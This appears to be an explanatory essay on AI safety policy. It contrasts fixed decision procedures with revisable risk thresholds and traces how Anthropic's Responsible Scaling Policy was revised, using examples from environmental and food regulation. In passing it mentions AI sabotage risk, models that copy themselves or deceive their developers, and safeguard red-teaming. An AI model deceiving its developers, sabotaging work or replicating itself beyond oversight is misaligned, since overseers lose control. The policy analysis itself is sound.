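# Fixing Decision Procedures Rather Than Risk Thresholds in AI Safety Policy

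## What it means to fix a procedure and leave the threshold open

AI safety policies are the rules by which companies and governments try to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. These policies usually contain both thresholds and decision procedures. A threshold is a stated level of capability, computing power, exposure or risk that triggers a duty when a system or activity reaches it. A decision procedure is the set of steps that must come before a decision. It specifies who evaluates, who reviews, what they publish and who decides.

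Knowledge about AI changes quickly, so a threshold that looked sensible when it was written may look wrong a year later. Some policies therefore make the procedure hard to change but allow the thresholds to be revised through it, an arrangement referred to here as procedural entrenchment. This might let a policy keep up with the evidence when a fixed threshold would become outdated, but it might also let a company complete every step and then do what it had already planned to do.

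### Safety frameworks and the thresholds in them

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, have written much of this policy themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research group that had proposed the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework. Four more joined them later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

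METR also found that nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds and eight have conditions for halting development, but all twelve have some provision for accountability and some provision for updating the framework itself. The count does not distinguish vague provisions from strict ones.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes thresholds as predefined notions of risk that indicate when a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards. The Forum argues that decisions about safety measures become ad hoc without thresholds, and that some safeguards take so long to build that a developer has to start before the danger arrives. The three types of threshold in use or under discussion measure different things.

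A capability threshold describes something a model can do. A model reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*, further tests had persuaded it that the model met the threshold.

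Compute thresholds are based on a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs to train it. The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and places heavier duties on its provider. The United States once had a similar threshold that was ten times higher. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

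A risk threshold states directly how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. AI has few examples, so the clear ones come from other fields. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper found no sign that AI companies had comparable limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Those figures define how severe a harm must be to count, but not how likely it may be before the company must act.

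The closer a threshold is to the harm people care about, the harder it is to measure. A developer can forecast training compute before training starts, but compute is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms may allow high-risk systems with less compute than expected. Estimates of risk itself are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger, with risk thresholds helping to decide where the capability thresholds should be set. This approach is sensible, but it means developers use proxies for risk, which need to be checked against the risk itself from time to time.

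### Two ways to make a rule hard to change

Entrenching a rule makes it harder to change than the same body's ordinary rules. The familiar kind of entrenchment is formal. Amending the US Constitution requires supermajorities, while changing a statute formally requires only ordinary majorities. Levinson and Sachs (2015) argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that lawyers have focused too much on formal entrenchment and overlooked what they call functional entrenchment, or more plainly, practical entrenchment. In this kind, the procedure for amending the rule stays the same, but changing the rule would harm or embarrass those who did it.

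Their main example is Social Security, the US public pension. Congress could repeal it by the same process as any other statute, but the programme created a large, organised group of beneficiaries who would fight repeal. In a smaller example, taken from the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, a legislature wants to keep bicycles out of a park but cannot pass an unrepealable ban, so it replaces the concrete paths with gravel. A later legislature could bring the cyclists back, but it would have to pay for new paths.

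Levinson and Sachs's work on framework statutes, laws that set out how a legislature will make later decisions, is the closest to AI policy. The Gramm-Rudman Act, a US law meant to force Congress towards a balanced budget, could not stop a later majority from repealing it. To the extent that it worked, it did so by making that majority act in public and face the political consequences.

Voluntary safety frameworks depend heavily on pressure of this kind. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the AI company Anthropic's framework, wrote in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the original idea relied only on a company being embarrassed to fall short of a standard it had publicly tied to safety, and did not need ironclad commitments. Anthropic could always revise its policy, but many readers had taken it as a promise to be kept whatever happened, and some saw any loosening as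 dishonourable. The policy therefore had practical entrenchment with almost no formal entrenchment, and the practical entrenchment protected the thresholds as much as anything else in the document.

A rule's survival alone is weak evidence that it is entrenched. Levinson and Sachs observe that laws against homicide have lasted because people still want them, and nobody would call those laws entrenched. Similarly, a reporting duty that survives several revisions of a safety framework may be hard to remove, or it may impose so little burden that no one has tried to remove it.

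### Four things a policy can fix

A policy can keep a duty to evaluate and publish reasons fixed while its risk thresholds change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, requires the company to publish a report every three to six months explaining whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The duty leaves the conclusion open, but the company must reach one and publish it where others can criticize it.

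In external review, people outside a developer or agency assess its judgement of risk. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. A pilot like this does not make review part of a fixed procedure unless the developer has to arrange it even at inconvenient times.

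A policy can also fix the rule for amending it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, the board approves them in consultation with a separate trust, and the company must publish the new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. This rule covers the whole document, so a capability threshold is formally as easy to change as the duty to publish reports. If the duty proves firmer in practice, the amendment rule is not the reason.

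The last candidate is a formula that specifies what action to take on given evidence. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, has one. A model that reaches the "High" capability level is not released until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. The formula can stay the same when the definitions of these levels change, so a model that meets next year's definition of High will still need the safeguards.

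A formula dictates a result, while the other three only make someone stop and explain. It therefore looks like the strictest of the four, but how strict it is in practice depends on who decides whether its condition is met. Under OpenAI's governance framework, people decide whether a model has reached a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence, including test scores, and the formula applies only after that. Koessler and colleagues similarly advise that, at least for now, risk estimates should inform decisions but never be the sole basis of a strict rule, because the estimates are too unreliable.

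### Where procedure and substance run together

A procedural rule such as "evaluate every six months" still contains a number, the longest anyone may have to wait for a fresh assessment. Whether six months is too long depends on how much models improve in that time, and any estimate of that can go out of date. Anthropic partly addresses this with an extra duty to publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but this adds another threshold, which is not quantified.

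Procedures can depend on thresholds more directly. Anthropic must obtain external review of a risk report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if the company concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Changing that threshold therefore changes when review is required, even if the clause on review stays the same. Similarly, the EU's compute threshold helps determine which developers have the heavier evaluation duties.

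Rules for handling uncertainty also blur the line between procedure and threshold, because they have the same effect as moving the threshold. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level, some weeks before it concluded that the model had reached it. According to its governance framework, the company has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were. Another developer could copy OpenAI's threshold word for word but wait for positive proof, and so stop at a later and more dangerous model.

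Sometimes the authorities fix a procedure for making thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the passage METR reproduces, calls for developers to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Developers choose the tiers, but when a model reaches the top one, they have to add another above it. California's law is looser. Developers must describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but the passage sets no level for them.

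A rough test for mixed cases like these is whether a developer could obey the rule in full and still decide either way. If so, the rule is mainly procedural, even if it contains a number. A duty to publish reasons twice a year passes, since a company can publish reasons for releasing a model or for holding it back. A ban on releasing High-capability models without safeguards fails, because it excludes one of the choices. The worry about a rule that allows either decision is that it may not influence which one the developer makes. This is called compliance on paper, where the developer carries out the required steps without their affecting the decision or the risk.

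### Four questions for every case

AI companies' safety frameworks are new, but older fields have decades of experience with keeping a procedure fixed while the limits change. However, an air quality standard is hard to compare with a company's safety framework unless someone asks the same questions about both.

1. What did the rule-makers fix?
2. What moved?
3. Who could change each?
4. Did the procedure ever change a decision?

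The third question has to be answered separately for the procedure and the threshold, and for each body involved. California's legislature can amend Senate Bill 53 as it can any other state law, but a developer bound by the bill cannot. The developer can, however, change the thresholds in the framework that the law requires it to publish.

The fourth is the hardest to answer, because it requires showing that a decision would have been different without the procedure. Evidence could include delays, refusals and added safeguards, preferably with a record that ties them to the procedure. OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 provide both good and poor evidence. The company linked its pause on some Astra work directly to the finding that it could not rule out the Critical level. It also halted part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. But OpenAI's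 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the wider slowdown to that finding, a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and rapid progress in OpenAI's own research, so the threshold was not the only cause. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework that contained the threshold.

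## Why a fixed procedure might outlast a fixed number, and why it might produce only paperwork

OpenAI's plan to revise its framework could be a sensible response to new evidence or a self-serving attempt to loosen a rule that had become burdensome. A threshold that nobody may revise prevents both. People who favour procedural entrenchment hope that a good procedure can allow sensible revisions and block self-serving ones.

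### Agreeing on how to decide

People who disagree about a risk threshold can often agree on how to set it. One expert may think a model is too dangerous to release once it can help a trained chemist make a nerve agent, while another may draw the line only when it can guide someone with no training. Neither is likely to accept the other's threshold as permanent law. Both might still accept a rule that developers must test each model before release, publish the results and let outsiders check them, partly because each expects the results to support their own view. The results will disappoint one of them, and they may then argue about who the outsiders should be.

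John Hart Ely, a US constitutional scholar, made an argument of this type in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He read the US Constitution as mostly a set of rules about who decides and how, which leaves most policy to elected politicians. He observed that attempts to fix a substantive choice in the Constitution had gone badly. The Constitution protected slavery until a civil war ended the practice, and the ban on alcohol ratified in 1919 lasted only until 1933. Ely wanted judges to leave most policy alone but to step in when the process broke down, either because people in power were blocking others from replacing them or because a majority was denying a minority fair representation.

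Slavery and Prohibition are only two examples, and the Constitution's guarantee of religious freedom has lasted since 1791. Another constitutional scholar, Laurence Tribe, objected in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980) that nobody can design a fair process without first deciding substantive questions, such as who deserves a vote and which minorities need protection. The same is true of AI, where someone who thinks the main danger is terrorism will want different evaluators from someone who thinks it is a model that deceives its developer.

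Ely trusted the political process because voters can remove the people who run it. The public cannot remove a developer's board, so a company that writes, applies and revises its own thresholds looks rather like the self-protecting insiders he wanted judges to restrain. His argument therefore supports fixing a procedure only if the procedure gives some power to people outside the company.

### Keeping later decisions close to the original aim

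A legislature that delegates decisions to an agency has a related problem, because the agency knows more than the legislators do and may drift away from what they wanted. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators use procedures to limit this drift. Punishing an agency afterwards takes a lot of time and resources, so legislators make it announce its plans, collect comments and respond to evidence before it acts. The agency cannot surprise them with a finished decision, and anyone who stands to lose has time to complain. The agency can adapt its policy to new conditions without a new law, while the groups the law was meant to help keep their influence over that policy.

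Legislators can also decide who bears the burden of proof, which may matter more than any number. A US drug maker must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, required the Environmental Protection Agency to show that a chemical already on the market was dangerous before restricting it, and the agency restricted only a handful over the next forty years. OpenAI took the same approach as drug law when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

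However, such a procedure protects the aims of whoever wrote it. If an industry has enough influence when a law is written, the procedure may favour that industry for decades. When a developer writes its own procedure, no separate body fills the legislature's role.

### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this argument to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They compare a fixed rule to a guardrail, which works when the route is already known. They prefer a leash, which lets a dog explore but needs someone to hold it. To write a good fixed rule, a regulator has to know the right action or outcome in advance, and with AI it often does not. For example, a ban on using race as a variable might not stop a model from discriminating, because the model could learn to do so from postal codes. The ban could also prevent the developer from finding and correcting the problem.

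Their alternative is management-based regulation. The law requires each firm to identify its own risks, plan how to control them, carry out the plan, check the results and update the plan, but the firm chooses the methods. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving test car that hit and killed a pedestrian at night in Arizona in 2018. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing in the dark. This is speculation about a single accident, but it illustrates what a reviewer could add.

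*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that such planning rules are most useful when results are hard to measure and firms either differ widely or change quickly. A limit on results, such as a maximum level of emissions, is attractive when the regulator can measure them cheaply. A rule requiring particular equipment works when firms are alike and their technology is stable.

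Frontier AI meets most of these conditions. The worst harms are rare or have never happened, so a regulator cannot count them, and the technology changes within months. But the developers are few and build broadly similar systems, whereas the EPA's planning rule for chemical accidents covered more than 15,000 facilities. The case for planning rules therefore depends much more on how quickly the technology changes than on differences between firms. With so few developers, a regulator could also review every plan before a company acted on it. Coglianese and Lazer note that Canada did this for fish processors, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked the resources to do so.

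Coglianese and Crum accept some fixed rules. They would allow a rule requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis line, because the risk is specific and the right response is fairly clear. They also accept that someone must decide which AI systems need a leash. They suggest asking what is the worst that could happen, which is a sensible start but leaves the regulator with another threshold to set.

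### When a revisable number beats a fixed one

A small model makes the trade-off more concrete. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that the right position for a threshold on some scale of capability moves unpredictably as knowledge and technology change, and that each year's movement is independent of the others, with standard deviation s. The variances add up, so a threshold that was exactly right at the start and has not been changed since has an expected squared error of s²t after t years.

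The people who revise a threshold can follow the right position, but imperfectly. They have a constant remaining bias, b, perhaps because they would profit from a looser limit. They also make estimation errors with mean zero and standard deviation e. Their expected squared error is b² + e², however many years have passed.

The fixed and revisable thresholds are equally accurate when s²t = b² + e², which gives:

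t = (b² + e²) / s²

After that point, the revisable threshold is expected to be more accurate.

| Bias (b) | Estimation error (e) | Yearly drift (s) | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | about 0.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.25 years |

If the drift triples, the fixed number loses its advantage nine times as soon, after about seven months instead of five years. If external review halves the bias, the break-even time falls from five years to two, but halving the estimation error only reduces it to four and a quarter. With these numbers, making the decider more independent helps the procedure more than making the test more precise.

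The model favors the fixed number by assuming it was set perfectly. If the people who set it had the same bias and estimation error as later revisers, its expected squared error would be b² + e² + s²t, and it would be less accurate than a revised number as soon as the right position moved. A fixed number is therefore most useful when the people who set it were less biased or better informed than later revisers would be. This could happen if a company chose a threshold before it had a valuable model that the threshold might stop.

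The model also understates the revisable threshold's error, because it assumes constant revision. In practice, errors build up between reviews. With s = 3, b = 2 and e = 1, the expected squared error is 5 just after a review but 14 a year later.

More seriously, squared error treats a threshold that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount. A later revision can end the delay caused by a strict threshold, but it cannot undo a catastrophe that a lax one allowed. Developers who profit from releasing models are also likely to err towards laxity every time, and b² is the same whether the bias is towards laxity or strictness. If they start each revision from the previous threshold rather than from the evidence, small concessions could accumulate and increase the bias. Accounting for these problems strengthens the case for a fixed number, at least if it is strict.

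The model also leaves out the time that safety staff spend on the procedure's paperwork instead of other work. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, summarise a Harvard workshop where one participant estimated that the paperwork for the EPA's chemical accident rule took close to 100,000 hours of management time a year.

### Carrying out the steps without serving the purpose

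A procedure's ability to absorb new evidence is worth very little if the procedure has no effect on decisions. The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell explain how this can happen in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). An organisation may adopt a policy and then ignore it, or it may carry out the policy thoroughly, with staff, budgets and reports, even though the work does little for the policy's purpose. They argue that the second problem has become more common as outsiders have demanded more evidence that organisations keep their promises. Activities are easier to count than results, so organisations perform and report the activities.

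A procedure can produce only paperwork even when the developer acts in good faith. The developer could spend months running every biological test in its framework and publish every score, while the tests missed the abilities that would help an attacker. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had run the tests would find nothing wrong. A safety case can fail in the same way, as the one for Britain's Nimrod aircraft did.

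Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning rules where results are hard to measure, but in those situations a regulator will also struggle to tell whether the planning is any good, which complicates the argument for such rules. They acknowledge the problem and conclude that planning rules will usually still need government enforcement.

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, is a large-scale example of a law that fixes the procedure but not the result. A federal agency must publish a detailed study before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment, but it does not have to choose the least harmful option. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast saw the act as a way for Congress to give environmental groups an earlier and more effective role in agencies' decisions.

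In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a planned ski resort in a Washington State national forest argued that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for limiting environmental damage before it could issue a permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. The Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected the area to lose its entire herd of mule deer, as long as it had studied the loss first.

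In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court also gave agencies more freedom over what to study. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The agency's study ran to more than 3,600 pages, but in 2023 an appeals court threw out the agency's approval of the railway, partly because the study had not dealt properly with the extra drilling and refining it would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of their studies.

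In this example, Congress fixed a duty to study and publish, and left agencies to decide case by case how much harm was acceptable. Congress can amend the duty, and in 2023 it added page limits and deadlines. The courts have changed how much force the duty has without changing its text.

The procedure has affected some projects. The Utah railway lost its approval for almost two years before regaining it. Bradley Karkkainen describes a less visible effect in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002). Agencies often avoid the full study by promising to reduce a project's harm enough that it no longer counts as significant. The act thus influenced projects partly because its procedure was slow, expensive and enforceable in court. Making the procedure cheaper and judges more deferential saves time but gives agencies less reason to change their plans. A developer's duty to publish its reasons will be weaker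 still if nobody has the power to reject them.

### What happened when governments made firms plan

Court cases show what a procedure permits, but they provide little evidence of what firms usually do under one. Coglianese and Lazer start with the firm's incentives. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can force the company to act on what it finds, and planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would benefit only the public and cost the company $2 million. The company now expects to lose $100,000, so it would prefer not to plan.

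AI developers have a similar incentive to test their models gently when crossing a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards. Making the test compulsory helps only if someone else can judge whether the developer tried hard enough. Coglianese and Lazer therefore conclude that a rule forcing firms to act on their findings also needs rules that make the planning transparent.

Massachusetts took a softer approach with its Toxics Use Reduction Act. Firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must write a plan for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they do not have to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Firms have a reason to do this when using less of a chemical also saves money. An AI developer has a similar interest in preventing the theft of its models, but much less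 interest in delaying a profitable release to reduce a small chance of catastrophe.

The results in food safety are more mixed. In the late 1990s, US meat and poultry plants had to start identifying the points where contamination could occur, setting their own limits at those points and keeping records. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44 of them, mostly because the plants had not analysed their hazards fully. FDA inspectors visited each seafood processor only once a year. About half the time, the production line they had chosen was not running, so they could only read the paperwork.

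Yet food apparently became safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. The Department of Agriculture had also combined the planning rules with numerical standards for Salmonella and E. coli, so the improvement is not evidence that procedures work without such standards.

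Better evidence comes from the fourteen states that, in the early 1990s, made industrial facilities plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 plants and compared those covered by the laws with those that were not. Toxic releases fell more at the plants that had to plan. In related work that Coglianese and Nash report, Bennear found that facilities under these laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable facilities elsewhere. This is the best reason here to think that compulsory planning can change what firms do, even when the law doesn't require a particular result.

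This evidence is not conclusive, because states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution. Plants also report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that better monitoring by regulators could make reported releases either rise or fall, depending on whether the regulators can verify them. A fall in the reported figures might therefore partly reflect a change in reporting.

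Improvements like these may not last without further effort. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?* examined techniques that facilities adopted voluntarily between 1991 and 2001, not the effects of planning laws. The techniques reduced releases substantially at first, but the effect disappeared within four to five years unless facilities kept adopting new ones. If safety planning works the same way, a duty to plan once will achieve much less than a duty to keep planning.

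Other studies at the Harvard workshop found weaker effects. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, managers at firms whose customers had required them to adopt environmental management systems reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at firms without such systems, but no significant difference in other areas. In a voluntary programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements predated the programme. A project to clean up the Charles River in Boston was more successful, but the researchers gave much of the credit to the accompanying inspections and enforcement.

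Many people at the workshop thought the largest environmental improvements required heavy investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning rules alone could make firms go that far. They wanted regulators to also require particular technologies or strict results. Planning might similarly lead an AI developer to adopt cheap safeguards willingly, but it might not make the developer hold back a finished model for months, which is closer to a heavy investment or a change in business strategy.

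## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: thresholds rewritten, reporting duties kept

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework, centred on a promise to hold a model back until its safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise and relied more on duties to assess risks and publish the results. Anthropic can change any part of the policy and has issued nine versions in under three years, so the revisions show which rules last without formal protection.

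Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a changelog that goes back to the policy's first version. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current on December 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page.

### Numbers that lasted thirteen months

In 2023 Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. The company would pause training or release if a model was about to reach a level and the safeguards for it were not ready.

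The policy also required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months and to use 1% of compute for elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do. Anthropic had to leave a buffer large enough that a model that passed its tests would become dangerous only after developers scaled it up about sixfold.

Version 2.0 removed all of these numbers in October 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the policy's first year. It finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and taking its best answer. In one risk area, staff did not design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because they had no reliable way to predict it. They also replaced some placeholder tests without amending the policy, although the policy arguably required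 an amendment. Anthropic judged that these lapses all posed minimal risk.

The company mostly responded by changing the rules. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how a model would improve with more scaling. Testers now had to match the effort they would expect from an attacker, instead of spending a fixed 1% on elicitation. The explanation for the longer interval is plausible, and a three-day delay is trivial, but a deadline that a company can double after missing it offers little protection against a more serious delay.

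These numbers were part of the decision procedure, not risk thresholds, so the early history does not fit the idea of a fixed procedure with changing thresholds. Version 2.0 also replaced predefined tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from the danger. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for its Board to approve them in advance. In return, it added internal reports on capabilities and safeguards and committed to seeking criticism from staff and outside experts.

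Anthropic changed the thresholds at the same time. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. From version 2.0 on, such a model would instead trigger further testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's commitment to work out the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one.

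The timing of version 2.2 looks worse. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level it was about to use for the first time. The standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Now it also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised, so it no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

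Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's safeguards, and that a few dishonest employees would add little to that danger. This may be right, but the company removed the requirement days before it would have applied, and it describes the change on its updates page as a minor revision to a footnote.

### What version 3.0 removed and what it added

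By early 2026 Anthropic's models were getting close to another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. It said that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

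Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold and the duty attached to it. Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy kept only a higher threshold for automating AI research. The policy also left out nuclear and radiological weapons, and the researchers found no explanation for the omission.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that commitment, which is its largest change. It instead separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

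Anthropic's recommendations for all developers can differ greatly from its own plans. For models that dramatically accelerate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, monitor its AI development closely, assess its models' alignment and publish what it finds. For chemical and biological weapons, it promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better ones. It does not promise to meet its own recommendations if other companies ignore them.

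Two conditional promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has a model at the threshold for automating AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

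Even the old promise had an exception, since version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Version 2.0 extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, although Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if others did not match them, whereas under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

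Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with Risk Reports every three to six months, outside review of some of those reports, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and "not hard commitments". The company says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them.

One of Anthropic's goals was to find ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was demanding, but Anthropic chose it and decided for itself whether it had been met.

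### The argument over dropping the promise

Anthropic's official reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training would not have helped anyone.

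Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he explained that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have called for protection against state-backed attackers, and he saw no way to achieve this in time without a pause that could last years. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to find that none had, but he did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable judgement.

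Without such a drastic consequence, the people who measure a model against a threshold can be more candid, but they have less power to make the company act on what they find.

Karnofsky also thought a pause would probably have come at the wrong time. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected this gap to be long for other dangers too, and feared that a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

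Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and rely on the exception, or drop it and explain why. Relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an honest change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, and they had already doubted that the company would ever pause.

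They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would attract public attention and perhaps intervention by regulators. A report concluding that the risk was too high but the company would go ahead anyway would attract much less. They suggested that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals, or required the Board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Requiring Board approval would have put a stronger check before a release without deciding in advance whether the model would be released.

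Critics cared more about the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to be open about a promise it was not going to keep. But he argued that people had relied on the promise, and that Anthropic had benefited from their belief that it was firm. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that anyone who doubted this could not have read the policy. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had told him the policy bound the company.

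Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. A commenter on his post pointed out that Karnofsky himself had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable, so he and Karnofsky agreed more than the tone of their argument suggests. They disagreed about how serious the consequences should be for a company that abandons a promise. This matters for the new duties too, because the main thing protecting them is the embarrassment Anthropic would face for dropping them. If Anthropic could withstand the embarrassment of abandoning its best-known promise, it could probably withstand the embarrassment of dropping a report.

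### How Anthropic produces a Risk Report

Much of the new policy depends on the Risk Reports. A report must cover every model Anthropic has publicly released, and any internal model it thinks poses much greater risks of misalignment or of automating research than the models in earlier reports. The procedure in version 3.4 has five main steps.

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
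2. The company asks staff to look for weaknesses in the methods and gaps in the evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They also make the final decision on any plans for development or release that follow from it.
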